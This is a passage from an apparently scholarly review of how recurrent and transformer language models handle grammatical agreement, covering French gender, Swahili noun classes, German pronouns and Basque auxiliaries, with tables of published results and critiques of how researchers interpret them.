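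In the table's other rows, the network scored 99 and 100 percent on plural sentences without an attractor, even though "les" does not mark gender. The network has therefore clearly learned the gender of the plural nouns, so the articles can matter only when a sentence has an attractor.

Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the network does well on sentences whose attractor differs in number from the subject because the articles interfere less. This explanation fits "la robe avec les sacs est", where only the correct noun has a gendered article. It is harder to reconcile with "les robes avec le sac sont", where the only gendered article belongs to the wrong noun. A network that mainly followed articles should do worst on sentences like this, but it scored above 95 percent.

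Number is a better explanation for these sentences. The verb "sont" and both candidate adjectives, "bleues" and "bleus", are plural, so they match "robes" and rule out "sac". The network can therefore use number to find the right noun and then take the gender from it. It can't do this when both nouns have the same number.

The five-point gap between singular and plural sentences whose nouns match in number still needs explaining. Articles could be the cause, but only if "la" on the subject helps more than "le" on the attractor hurts, since the singular sentence contains both. The network could also be treating "les robes avec les sacs" as a mixed group, which takes the masculine in French, but then it should also make many errors on "les robes avec le sac sont", and it doesn't.

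A better test would hide the article's gender without changing its number. French does this before a vowel, where "le" and "la" both become "l'". Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, used "l'" this way when they taught networks the gender of new nouns. Reliance on articles is a reasonable guess at the cause of one five-point gap in the 2022 results, but number accounts for more of the pattern.

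The high scores also come from fairly easy sentences. In the published examples, the attractor always follows "avec" and is never the subject of a relative clause. Attractors in that position lowered accuracy on number agreement to 71 percent.

### When two nouns share one adjective

The phrase "la robe avec le sac" ("the dress with the bag") gets its gender from its head, "robe". A phrase like "les prix et les dépenses" ("the prices and the expenses") has no single head, so a model has to compute its gender from its parts. "Prix" is masculine and "dépenses" is feminine, and French requires a masculine adjective if at least one of the nouns is masculine. With "ou" ("or") instead of "et" ("and"), either gender is acceptable.

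An, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models*, tested four recurrent networks on such phrases. Three had learned from the French Treebank, a parsed corpus of about half a million words, and two of these had also learned from its syntax trees. The fourth was an LSTM trained on 138 million words of web text. For each sentence An and colleagues calculated

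masculine preference = surprisal of the feminine adjective − surprisal of the masculine adjective

so a positive value means that the network expects the masculine form.

An and colleagues began with single nouns, as in "Les coûts sont importants" ("The costs are important"). All four networks handled number correctly, but only the LSTM trained on web text adjusted its preference to the gender of the noun. The researchers think the others probably failed because adjectives after "be" are less common than verbs. Training on syntax trees did not improve gender agreement.

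The LSTM then gave these results on 24 sets of sentences with "et":

| First noun | Second noun | Correct adjective | Network's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | masculine | masculine | masculine |
| feminine | masculine | masculine | masculine |
| masculine | feminine | masculine | none |
| feminine | feminine | feminine | feminine |

An and colleagues describe this as a weighted sum of the two nouns' features in which the later noun counts for more. With *g* = 1 for a masculine noun and −1 for a feminine one, it can be written as

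masculine preference ≈ *c* + *a* × *g*₁ + *b* × *g*₂, where *b* is larger than *a*

and *c* is a general leaning towards the masculine. For a masculine noun followed by a feminine one, the sum is *c* + *a* − *b*, which is near zero if *b* exceeds *a* by about *c*. The French rule is not a sum of this kind, because a single masculine noun has the same effect as two, wherever it stands. The network also behaved in much the same way with "ou" as with "et", although the rule applies only to "et".

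It was not simply adding up all the nouns it had seen, though. An and colleagues compared two sentences with the same pair of nouns:

- "Je croyais que les prix et les dépenses étaient importants" ("I thought that the prices and the expenses were important"). Both nouns belong to the subject of "étaient".
- "Nous avons accepté les prix et les dépenses étaient importantes" ("We accepted the prices and the expenses were important"). "Les prix" is the object of "accepté", and "les dépenses" begins a new clause, so the adjective must be feminine.

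After "accepté", the LSTM's preference depended only on the second noun. After "croyais que", it had no clear preference when the nouns differed in gender. The LSTM therefore used the earlier verb to identify the nouns in the subject, which is good evidence of sensitivity to structure, but it did not combine their genders correctly.

The three small networks may have seen too few mixed-gender subjects to learn from, but scarce data is a weaker explanation for the LSTM's errors. An and colleagues found only 20 subjects in the French Treebank that joined a masculine and a feminine noun with "et" and had a predicate that showed gender; 19 of them took the masculine. If such subjects are about as common in web text, the LSTM's 138 million words contained more than 5,000 of them, nearly all with the masculine.

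### Newer models and other languages

*Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models* (Táboas García and Wanner, 2025) tested 25 transformers with between 12 million and 7.8 billion parameters on Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Russian. Linguists wrote the more than 5,000 test examples by hand. The examples included stereotypical pairings of gender and occupation as well as unexpected ones, such as female lawyers and male nurses, so that a model could not just rely on stereotypes.

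The score reflects the size of the preference as well as its direction. For each wrong form, they calculated

P(correct form) ÷ (P(correct form) + P(wrong form))

and averaged the results. A model with no preference scores 0.5. Most of the tests with adjectives offer four forms, such as the Portuguese "vazio", "vazios", "vazia" and "vazias" ("empty"), which differ in number as well as gender. The scores therefore don't measure gender alone, and the overall averages also include verbs that agree in person and number.

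The best models trained on a single language averaged 0.92 in Spanish, 0.91 in Italian, 0.95 in Portuguese and 0.92 in Russian. Salamandra, a multilingual model with 7.8 billion parameters, scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in all four. Most other multilingual models did worse than the best single-language ones.

For most constructions, adding a relative clause with an attractor lowered the scores only slightly. The exception was an adjective after an ordinary verb, as in "Las voluntarias que ayudaron a los refugiados cayeron enfermas" ("The volunteers who helped the refugees fell ill"). Here "enfermas" agrees with the feminine "voluntarias", but the masculine "refugiados" comes between them. All the models had difficulty with these sentences, and on the Russian ones Salamandra scored only 0.52, close to no preference.

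A likely reason is that the verb does not determine which noun the adjective describes. In "El conserje dejó la puerta abierta" ("The janitor left the door open"), "abierta" describes the object, whereas an adjective after "is" normally describes the subject. The construction is probably also less common than adjectives after "is", and the test cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of complexity.

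Some other errors had nothing to do with sentence structure. Several multilingual models had trouble with agreement between Italian and Portuguese articles and the nouns right after them. Táboas García and Wanner suggest that the models mistake very short articles, such as the Portuguese "o" and "a", for the beginnings of longer words.

They did not ask speakers to judge the sentences, so it is unclear what score to expect from a person. In *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) took pairs of Quebec French sentences from an official language guide and asked twelve native speakers to choose the better sentence in each pair. On average, 88 percent of the speakers agreed with the majority on adjective agreement and 87 percent on participles.

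MultiBLiMP, the set of minimal pairs that Jumelet and colleagues built for 101 languages, tests gender separately. It has gender pairs for verbs in 34 languages and for participles in 26. Jumelet and colleagues took sentences from parsed corpora and automatically changed the verb or participle to the wrong gender. The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest base version of three model families. (A base model has had no further training to follow instructions.)

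| Model | Verb, number | Verb, gender | Participle, number | Participle, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 87.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 87.2 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 79.8 | 80.2 | 85.7 | 80.9 |

Verb agreement in gender looks no harder for models than verb agreement in number, but the two averages cover different languages. The number pairs come from 90 languages, many of them with little text online. The gender pairs come from 34, and a statistical check clearly confirmed that verbs must agree in gender in only 22 of them, so some of the "wrong" sentences in the other 12 may be acceptable.

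Neither of these newer benchmarks repeats the test with "les prix et les dépenses". Jumelet and colleagues removed subjects that join several nouns, because the nouns' features may conflict, and Táboas García and Wanner leave such cases to future work. High scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show whether larger models have learned the rule that An and colleagues' LSTM missed.

### Too little text or too hard a sentence?

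If a model does well on one sentence and badly on another in the same language, the total amount of training text in that language can't explain the difference. So the French LSTM's errors with attractors come from the sentences. If two models perform differently on the same sentences, the cause must be their training text or their design. The three networks that failed on "Les coûts sont importants" were trained on less than half a percent as much text as the LSTM that passed. The amount of text was not the only difference, because the LSTM that passed also had larger layers, with 400 units compared with 256 in the plain LSTM trained on the treebank.

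Comparing published models is even less reliable. Táboas García and Wanner found that models trained on more text did not always score better. In Portuguese, a model trained on 17.5 gigabytes scored 0.95, while another trained on 589 gigabytes scored 0.90. The two also differ in design, vocabulary and the kind of text they learned from. Táboas García and Wanner suspect that well-edited text matters, but they did not test this.

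Jumelet and colleagues controlled better for the amount of text. Besides the large multilingual models, they tested Goldfish, a series of small models each trained on a single language with at most one gigabyte of text. The preference for the correct form was stronger in languages with more text online for the multilingual models, but not for Goldfish.

Goldfish models also did significantly better than the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters in 39 of the 70 languages they cover, and significantly worse in only 7. In Icelandic, the Goldfish model scored 98.4 percent and Llama 3 scored 85.3 percent. These results combine number, person and gender. They suggest that many of the large models' errors in less common languages come from their training mix, and that the grammar of those languages can be learned from a modest amount of text. The comparison does not rule out that multilingual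 models also do worse because they have to handle so many languages at once.

A similar contrast appears within German alone. In *GRUFF* (2026), a test of pronouns, models nearly always matched the traditional pronouns to the gender of the noun. But they almost never chose the new gender-neutral pronouns "xier" and "en" for gender-neutral nouns unless the text had already used one of them. The same models were tested on both kinds of pronoun, so the obvious explanation is that the new ones are rare.

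Jumelet and colleagues found another source of errors in the way models split words. Most current models break rare words into pieces, and when the correct form had more pieces than the wrong one, the models were more likely to choose the wrong one. A model that gets a long or rare form wrong may therefore still have identified the right noun.

### Eighteen noun classes in Swahili

French has two genders, while Swahili has 18 noun classes, which depend on meaning and number. Nouns usually carry a prefix for their class, and verbs and adjectives take a matching one. Kryvosheieva and Levy tested sentences such as "Nyumba za wanasayansi hawa wazee ni nyekundu" ("The houses of these old scientists are red"), where the adjective "nyekundu" has the prefix for houses and the wrong form, "wekundu", has the prefix for scientists.

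The study began with eight new test sets of 1,000 pairs each, and ten speakers judged a sample. Two sets failed this check and were dropped. On the other six, 18 versions of five multilingual transformers averaged 50.4 percent, where chance is 50. The best model, XGLM with 7.5 billion parameters, reached 60.1 percent and was the only one to score significantly above chance on every set. The same 18 models averaged 87 percent on the Hindi tests and 74 percent on the Basque ones.

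The models could have averaged near 50 percent without guessing. If every wrong form matches the nearer noun, as "wekundu" does, a model that always followed that noun would score zero. The average could therefore come from models that follow the subject in some sentences and the nearer noun in the rest.

The results depend on the sentence. Three models scored above 70 percent on the easiest set, which has only "of" and a noun between the subject and the verb. Adding a word for "these" to that phrase lowered accuracy by about 14 points on average. The models' total exposure to Swahili was the same for both sets, so it can't explain the drop.

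Greater complexity may not be the whole reason either, because the added words agree with the nearer noun. In the example, "wanasayansi" ("scientists"), "hawa" ("these") and "wazee" ("old") all have the class of the scientists, so every addition repeats the wrong class. French articles raise the same question. The Swahili sets contain no control in which the added words lengthen the phrase without showing a class.

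Their sentences also all contain a second noun, unlike the French "la robe est bleue", so they don't show how often the models identify the subject's class when it is the only noun. Scarce data is a plausible reason for the low scores overall, but Kryvosheieva and Levy could not find out how much Swahili text three of the five model families were trained on.

Accuracy also rose with size among the XGLM versions trained on the same 30 languages, by roughly 1 to 3 points for each additional billion parameters, depending on the test set. Since these versions learned from the same collection of text, the improvement must come from model size. All the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and MultiBLiMP, which covers newer ones, does not include Swahili.

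## Do models treat gender as a property of the noun, or follow nearby cues?

A model that correctly completes "la robe est" with "bleue" may have learned that "robe" is feminine, or only that "robe" tends to occur with "la", "bleue" and many other feminine forms. A common noun appears in the training text with most of the words that agree with it, so high accuracy on familiar nouns, even with attractors, could result from either.

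New nouns make a better test. A French speaker who reads "j'ai vu la spadique" ("I saw the spadique") can tell from the article "la" that this invented noun is feminine. The speaker can then write "je ne vois pas de spadique verte" ("I don't see a green spadique") without having seen the noun with an adjective. Abstraction here means applying a gender learned from one kind of agreement to another kind.

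### Teaching a network a new noun

Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models*, tested this on an LSTM and a transformer with 12 layers. They trained both on the same 80 million words of French Wikipedia. They then made 20 new nouns, each by averaging the vectors of a feminine and a masculine noun with similar meanings:

**x**(new noun) = 0.5 × **x**(noun₁) + 0.5 × **x**(noun₂)

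For example, they averaged the feminine "bague" (ring) with the masculine "bracelet". The averages were not exactly neutral, since the LSTM treated ten of the new nouns as feminine and ten as masculine before any teaching.

To teach the network a noun's gender, the researchers gave it one to ten short sentences and made a single gradient step, a small adjustment that makes those sentences more probable. This step changed only the word vectors, so whatever the rest of the network had learned about agreement stayed fixed. The test then used a different kind of agreement, with up to six gender-neutral words before the agreeing word and no attractors.

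The table shows the LSTM's accuracy in percent after a single teaching sentence.

| Teaching sentence | Test sentence | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| article: "j'ai vu le/la [noun]" (I saw the [noun]) | adjective: "je ne vois pas de [noun] vert/verte" (I don't see a green [noun]) | 82.4 | 96.5 |
| article, as above | participle: "je ne vois pas de [noun] fixé/fixée" (I don't see a fixed [noun]) | 90.6 | 97.5 |
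| adjective: "je vois l'[noun] noir/noire" (I see the black [noun]) | relative pronoun: "je vois l'[noun] sur lequel/laquelle" (I see the [noun] on which) | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| participle: "je vois l'[noun] brisé/brisée" (I see the broken [noun]) | relative pronoun, as above | 95.6 | 92.5 |

The transformer learned more slowly, which Sukumaran and colleagues attribute to the step size they used. After five sentences with articles, it scored 88.6 percent on feminine nouns and 98.0 percent on masculine ones. After five sentences with adjectives or participles, it averaged about 94 percent. On nouns the models had seen at least 50 times, the LSTM scored 96.4 percent and the transformer 91.6 percent, so both handled new nouns almost as well as familiar ones.

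Both networks learned masculine nouns from articles better than feminine ones, even with ten examples. Familiar feminine nouns also scored about 4 points lower than masculine ones of similar frequency. When six words stood between a new noun and its adjective, the LSTM's accuracy fell by more than 10 percent for feminine nouns but did not fall for masculine ones. This pattern would be expected if a network defaults to the masculine when it fails to retain a noun's gender.

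The bias did not appear when the networks learned from adjectives or participles. Those conditions also used a different test, the relative pronoun, so either the teaching sentences or the test could be the cause. Teaching with an article and testing with a relative pronoun would help show which it is.

### How one step can carry gender to a new context

The transfer from articles to adjectives looks surprising at first, because the article comes before the noun. In "j'ai vu la [noun]", the network never has to predict an agreeing word after the noun. But both networks use the same vector for a word when they read it and when they predict it. On the prediction side, a gradient step changes the vector of each word in the vocabulary as follows:

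new vector = old vector − *r* × (*p* − *y*) × **h**

Here *r* sets the step size, *p* is the probability the network gave the word at that position, and *y* is 1 if the word came next and 0 otherwise. The vector **h** is the network's internal state, which it compares with every word's vector to predict the next word.

After "la", the state **h** has to resemble the vectors of nouns that often follow "la", or the network would not predict them. The new noun has *y* = 1 and a *p* close to zero, so its vector moves towards **h** and therefore towards the feminine nouns. When the noun later appears as input, the network processes it more like those nouns and predicts "verte". Its gender carries over only because its vector has moved closer to theirs.

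Sukumaran and colleagues measured this movement along a gender direction, which they defined as the difference between the vectors of the two original nouns. The new noun's vector moved towards the gender given in the teaching sentences. When those sentences gave no gender, it hardly moved towards either one.

Sukumaran and colleagues also looked at which other vectors had changed most. In the LSTM, these were mainly the vectors for words in the teaching sentences. In the transformer, the vector for "le" also changed a lot, even when "le" was not in those sentences and the noun was feminine. The vector for "la" did not change in this way, although "la" is slightly more frequent. They suggest that the transformer may group articles, nouns and adjectives by gender according to which words occur together, with no special role for the noun.

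The formula allows a simpler explanation. A word that is not in the sentence has *y* = 0, so its vector changes whenever the network gave it a noticeable probability. After "j'ai vu", the transformer may have given "le" a higher probability than "la". The overall frequency of the two articles does not settle this, because the change depends on their probabilities at that point in the sentence. If this explains the change to "le", the change is another sign of a masculine bias and reveals little about where the transformer stores a noun's gender.

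### French speakers on the same task

Sukumaran and colleagues gave a similar task to 25 native French speakers online. Each participant saw an invented noun in one sentence, which stayed on the screen, and completed a second sentence that required agreement. Participants were right 98.1 percent of the time with familiar nouns. With invented nouns whose endings did not suggest a gender, most scores were above 75 percent. The exceptions were feminine nouns tested with "lequel" or "laquelle", where accuracy was 62.9 percent when an adjective had shown the gender and 52.8 percent when a participle had.

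The speakers did worse than the networks and, like the networks, favoured the masculine, but their bias was strongest with relative pronouns, where the networks had none. Pronunciation may explain part of the difference. "Brisé" and "brisée" sound the same, as do "noir" and "noire", so a reader can easily miss the feminine ending. The networks treat every written form as a separate word, so for them the two forms are as different as any other pair.

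The tasks also differed. The networks only had to rank two forms, while the speakers wrote their own completions, and the researchers discarded completions that lacked the kind of word they wanted. Each of the speakers' scores on these nouns is based on at most 50 answers. The experiment still shows that one example is often not enough for people either, at least in this setting.

### Which values are the defaults?

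A default is a value that a network uses unless something in the sentence overrides it. To find one, researchers have to separate what the words contribute to a prediction from what the network would have predicted without them. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, did this for the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues by extending contextual decomposition, a method that Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018).

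The network processes the sentence as usual, but the method splits each internal value into a part *β*, which comes from a chosen word or phrase, and a part *γ*, which comes from everything else. The score of each possible next word then splits too:

score = *Dβ* + *Dγ* + *b*

*D* stands for the network's output weights, and *b* is a constant that it adds for that word whatever the sentence says.

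Dividing an LSTM's output among the terms that produced it is difficult because the LSTM passes sums through curved functions such as tanh, and the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. The method therefore adds the terms in every possible order and averages each term's contribution. Suppose a unit computes tanh(2 + 1) = 0.995, where the 2 comes from the subject and the 1 from the rest of the sentence. The 2 contributes 0.964 if it is added first and 0.233 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.599. The share of the 1, calculated the same way, is 0.396.

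The gates then multiply these shares together, and the researcher has to decide which products to attribute to the chosen phrase. Jumelet and colleagues attribute the subject's information to the subject even when other words control how much of it gets through. They do this because the verb's form depends on the subject, even though the words in between determine when to use it.

They could then test which verb form the LSTM would choose using only the subject's contribution or only the LSTM's built-in constants. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

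| Example | Whole network | Subject only | Constants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 |

The constants favour the singular almost every time, so singular is the default number. Predicting a plural verb requires evidence, which comes from the plural subject. In the first row, the subject alone does worse than the whole network because part of the support for a singular verb comes from elsewhere.

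For gender, the researchers used English pronouns in sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she". These pronouns depend on the gender of people, not the grammatical gender of nouns. The default was masculine, because the constants alone always favoured "he". The constant *b* was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which by itself makes "he" about five times as probable.

Clear evidence of gender could override this default. The LSTM preferred "he" in only 1.2 percent of sentences when both nouns were unambiguously female, but in 84.6 percent when both were stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse and housekeeper.

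The masculine default matches the training text, where "he" was nearly four times as frequent as "she". The singular default doesn't seem to match it, because the plural verb forms used in the test were more than five times as frequent in that text as the singular ones. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that frequency does not directly determine the default. However, the verb counts are hard to interpret because the English plural form "greet" is also the infinitive, so it occurs in many places where no verb has to agree with a plural subject.

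The exact percentages depend on technical choices. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that contextual decomposition only approximates a word's contribution. Jumelet and colleagues at first always added the constants before the other terms, instead of trying every order. In that version, removing the constants cut accuracy on simple singular sentences to 7.7 percent, compared with 69.7 percent in the final version. The defaults were singular and masculine in both versions, and a second, larger LSTM gave similar results.

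Newer translation systems still tend to use masculine forms. *ConGA* (2026) found that two systems mostly chose them when the English text didn't specify a person's gender. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), translation models often used the masculine form for a stereotypically male profession even when the English sentence contained "she".

*Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) offers a closer parallel to grammatical gender. It tested which Spanish determiners a GPT model chose for English nouns that name things. The model's choice matched the gender of the Spanish translation for 96 percent of masculine nouns and 80 percent of feminine ones, compared with 89 and 62 percent for people in an earlier experiment.

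### German pronouns, old and new

*GRUFF* extends the question to German pronouns. One of its sentences is "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" ("The vet said that ___ does not work at weekends"). Both the article "die" and the ending "-in" show that the vet is a woman, so the pronoun should be "sie". Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam tested seven open models of up to 70 billion parameters, comparing the probabilities of the masculine pronoun "er", the feminine "sie" and the new gender-neutral "xier" and "en".

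The models chose the established pronouns almost perfectly but almost never used the new ones without an earlier example. This fits word associations well, because "die" and "sie" occur together constantly, while "xier" and the gender-neutral article "dier" hardly ever do. But a model with an abstract category for gender-neutral nouns would also fail if it did not know which pronoun expresses that category. Failure on a nearly unknown word is therefore weak evidence about how a model stores the gender of familiar words. For "en", Mewes and colleagues also suspect a problem with word pieces, because the same letters end most German infinitives.

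In their other experiment, which is more informative about nearby cues, they put up to five sentences about another person, with a different pronoun, before the final sentence. Accuracy dropped sharply, and 57 to 95 percent of the errors repeated the other person's pronoun, depending on the model and the number of sentences. Averaged over all tests with an introductory sentence, accuracy was 66.5 percent for "er" and 63.2 percent for "sie". Three German speakers made no mistakes on a sample of 600.

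The final sentence still contained "die Tierärztin", which had been enough for the models to choose "sie" when that sentence stood alone. The models therefore still had the noun and its gender available, but a recently used pronoun often outweighed them. There was also no significant difference between "er" and "sie", so models need not default to the masculine when articles and nouns both show gender.

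A similar mixture appears in English. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They considered three influences on the choice of pronoun: the pronoun already linked to the person, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype attached to the person's job. None of these explained the models' choices alone, but together they accounted for 91 to 99.5 percent of them.

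### An abstract category or a bundle of associations?

A model may store a gender with each noun, use it for every kind of agreement, and default to the masculine when the gender is missing or unclear. This would explain why the French networks needed so few examples and why their errors favoured the masculine. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) offers some support from a small GPT-2 model, which showed behaviour typical of a whole class of words earlier in training than behaviour specific to single words. The opposite order would be more likely if the model had built its categories from individual words.

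On the other reading, "feminine" is only a name for a group of words that appear in similar contexts. This can also produce transfer, because a gradient step that moves a noun towards the nouns that follow "la" also moves it towards those that precede "verte". A masculine bias doesn't favour the first reading either, since associations between words will also produce that bias if the masculine ones are stronger.

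The most direct evidence for associations comes from German articles. "Der" is the article for masculine subjects and for feminine nouns in the dative and genitive. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) looked for changes to a model's weights that would swap two articles in one combination of gender and case without affecting any other combination. In six models, such changes often affected unrelated combinations that shared an article. Changes that swapped the same two articles in different combinations also involved many of the same weights.

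Drechsel and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations, but this does not rule out a gender category. Even a model that works out gender and case first should use some of the same weights for all uses of "der", because it produces the same word each time. The effects were also small, typically below one percentage point, and the largest model, with 3.2 billion parameters, showed less of this spillover.

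The French experiment let all word vectors change, including those of the articles. A better test would begin by changing only the new noun's vector. Sukumaran and colleagues propose this restriction themselves, and Studdiford and Misra have since used it for number. Their new nouns moved towards familiar nouns of the same number. Interventions developed on familiar nouns before the new ones were added also changed the verb after the new nouns.

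Researchers could teach a model a new noun using only articles to show its gender, then find the internal values that carry gender from familiar nouns to their adjectives. If adjectives, participles and relative pronouns all depend on one gender category, switching those values from feminine to masculine for the new noun should change all three. If the adjectives changed but the pronouns did not, the model would have separate associations for each kind of agreement.

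In French, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned gender as a category or as a consistent bundle of associations, because the words that agree with a noun nearly always indicate the same gender. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest studying Dutch, where memorising individual word pairs would be less efficient because the indefinite article does not show gender and the pronouns vary.

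## Can a recurrent network learn Basque, where the verb agrees with every argument?

Unlike a French adjective, which agrees with one noun, a Basque auxiliary can agree with three. To predict the auxiliary, a network must find all three nouns and distinguish their roles.

### How Basque marks roles

A verb's arguments are the participants it links together, such as its subject and object. Basque shows the role of each argument with an ending, which also shows whether the noun is singular or plural. The ergative ending marks the subject of a transitive verb, and the absolutive marks its object as well as the subject of an intransitive verb. The dative ending goes on the indirect object, such as the person who receives something. Ravfogel and colleagues, who tested an LSTM on Basque in 2018, give this example, which means "The cashiers gave the books to the customer":

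| Kutxazainek | bezeroari | liburuak | eman | dizkiote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cashiers | customer | books | given | auxiliary |
| ergative plural | dative singular | absolutive plural | | agrees with all three |

According to the University of the Basque Country's *Inflection*, a chapter of an online grammar, speakers build such auxiliaries from pieces in a fixed order. "Dizkiote" has five:

- *d*: the absolutive is third person
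- *i*: the root, in the form it takes when the clause has both an ergative and a dative
- *zki*: the absolutive is plural (the books)
- *o*: the dative is third person singular (the customer)
- *te*: the ergative is third person plural (the cashiers)

With several customers, *o* would change to *e*. The root also varies, generally coming from the verb "have" if the clause has an ergative argument and from "be" if it doesn't.

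The endings on the nouns are less tidy, because -ak has two uses.

| Case | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutive | -a | -ak |
| Ergative | -ak | -ek |
| Dative | -ari | -ei |

This is an example of syncretism, where one form serves two grammatical categories. "Pertsonak zuhaitzak ikusten ditu" would normally mean "The person sees the trees", but it can also mean "The tree sees the people". Word order doesn't show which meaning is intended, because it is fairly free in Basque and depends on what the speaker wants to emphasise.

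That sentence is ambiguous about who sees whom, but on either reading the ergative is singular and the absolutive plural, so the auxiliary is "ditu". The auxiliary is harder to predict when there is only one noun in -ak. "Kutxazainak ikusi" could continue with "du" ("the cashier has seen it") or with "ditu" ("he or she has seen the cashiers").

### Predicting the number of each argument

For their first test, Ravfogel and colleagues took sentences from Basque Wikipedia and tried to filter out articles that bots had written. They used about 936,000 sentences for training and 259,000 for testing. They hid one auxiliary in each sentence, and the network had to label the ergative, the absolutive and the dative each as "singular", "plural" or "none".

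The network was a bidirectional LSTM, made up of one LSTM that reads left to right and another that reads right to left, so it could use the words on both sides of the hidden auxiliary. Its word vectors included information about short sequences of letters, so it could recognise endings even on rare words. During training it received the correct answers, as in Linzen and colleagues' first English experiment, instead of only predicting words.

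Accuracy was 87.1 percent for the ergative, 93.8 percent for the absolutive and 98.0 percent for the dative. The dative looks easiest, but the network often failed to notice that there was one. Its recall for datives was only 54.9 percent. Recall here is the share of verbs with a given argument for which the network answers "singular" or "plural", whether or not it picks the right one. (This is how the absolutive can have a recall of 100 percent and a lower accuracy.)

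Accuracy and recall differ so much for the dative because datives are rare. Only about 3.5 percent of the sentences contain one, so a network that always predicted "none" would be right roughly 96.5 percent of the time, with a recall of zero. The actual network missed 45 percent of the datives. These misses occur in about 1.6 percent of all sentences and account for most of its 2 percent error rate.

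An LSTM that read only the words before the auxiliary did almost as well, with accuracies of 86.6, 91.7 and 98.2 percent.

Ravfogel and colleagues contrast these results with the accuracy of over 99 percent in English. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Basque network had to make three predictions with three options each, while the English network only had to choose between singular and plural for one subject.

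### Which clues did the network use?

To find out, they changed the information the network received in training and testing, or limited the data to simpler sentences. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then recall, in percent.

| Condition | Ergative | Absolutive | Dative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 87.1 / 80.0 | 93.8 / 100 | 98.0 / 54.9 |
| Case endings only, no words | 69.0 / 40.3 | 83.7 / 100 | 97.0 / 26.0 |
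| Words without case endings | 83.8 / 80.0 | 87.8 / 100 | 97.3 / 34.7 |
| Endings show number but not case | 86.0 / 79.3 | 93.3 / 100 | 97.3 / 38.1 |
| Sentences with one verb | 90.6 / 89.0 | 96.0 / 100 | 98.9 / 74.7 |
| Sentences without -ak | 90.9 / 81.1 | 96.6 / 100 | 98.6 / 67.7 |
| One verb and no -ak | 92.6 / 83.4 | 97.2 / 100 | 99.1 / 75.4 |

Given only the endings in their original order, the network still got 83.7 percent of the absolutives right. Ravfogel and colleagues take this as evidence that agreement can largely be predicted from endings and their order. But they don't report how often a fixed answer such as "singular" would be correct, so it is unclear how much the endings contributed.

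Removing the endings lowered ergative accuracy by only 3.3 points and absolutive accuracy by 6. The network must have had other clues to number, such as endings outside these three cases and function words that go with a singular or a plural.

In the next condition, they replaced each ending with a label for its number, so that -ek became "plural" and -ak became "ambiguous". Accuracy hardly changed, and they conclude that the network either makes little use of case or can make up for its absence. A simpler explanation is that the labels preserved most of the case information. The label "plural" covers -ek and the dative -ei, and "singular" covers -a and the dative -ari. Since datives are rare, "plural" nearly always means ergative and "singular" nearly always means absolutive. The labels mainly hid the difference between datives and the other cases, and dative recall is the one figure that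 fell sharply, from 54.9 to 38.1 percent.

Limiting the data to sentences with one verb raised ergative accuracy by 3.5 points and recall by 9. With a single verb, the network doesn't need to work out which noun belongs to which verb. These sentences are also shorter and simpler in other ways, so the number of verbs may not explain the whole gain.

Leaving out every sentence with -ak raised ergative accuracy by 3.8 points and absolutive accuracy by 2.8. Some of the gain probably comes from removing the ambiguity. But the remaining sentences also contain no nouns with the plural absolutive ending, so "singular" should be the right answer for the absolutive more often. The gain is therefore an upper limit on how much syncretism hurts accuracy here, at least for the absolutive.

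Even in sentences with one verb and no word ending in -ak, the network got the ergative wrong 7.4 percent of the time. A likely reason is that the test can hide the only evidence of the ergative's number, a flaw Ravfogel and colleagues found themselves. Basque speakers often leave out the ergative noun, because the auxiliary already gives its person and number. "Liburuak eman dizkiote" ("They gave him or her the books") is a complete sentence. Once the auxiliary is hidden, "eman" ("given") still suggests a giver, but nothing shows whether there was one or several. Of the sentences whose auxiliary marks a third-person plural ergative, 55 percent contain no word ending in -ek. Many names don't show number either.

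In such cases the network can only guess from context, and a Basque speaker would have to guess too. Without scores from speakers, we can't tell how far 87.1 percent is from the best possible result.

### Restoring the endings

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore reversed the task. They left the verbs intact, removed the case endings from nouns and other words, and trained the network to restore them. In the sentence about the cashiers, the verb "dizkiote" requires a plural ergative, a plural absolutive and a singular dative. The network has to match each role to the right noun and add -ek, -ak and -ari.

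They scored each ending by its F1, which combines precision and recall. For the ending -ek, for example, precision is the share of the network's -ek endings that are correct. Recall now has its more usual meaning, the share of the original -ek endings that the network restored.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 in percent for the full task and two controls. One control hides the verb forms. The other is a simple classifier that receives only one word.

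| Ending | Full sentence | Verb forms hidden | Single word |
|---|---|---|---|
| -a (absolutive singular) | 85.5 | 78.1 | 55.2 |
| -ak (absolutive plural or ergative singular) | 83.2 | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| -ek (ergative plural) | 78.2 | 65.4 | 49.5 |
| -ari (dative singular) | 78.8 | 67.5 | 56.5 |
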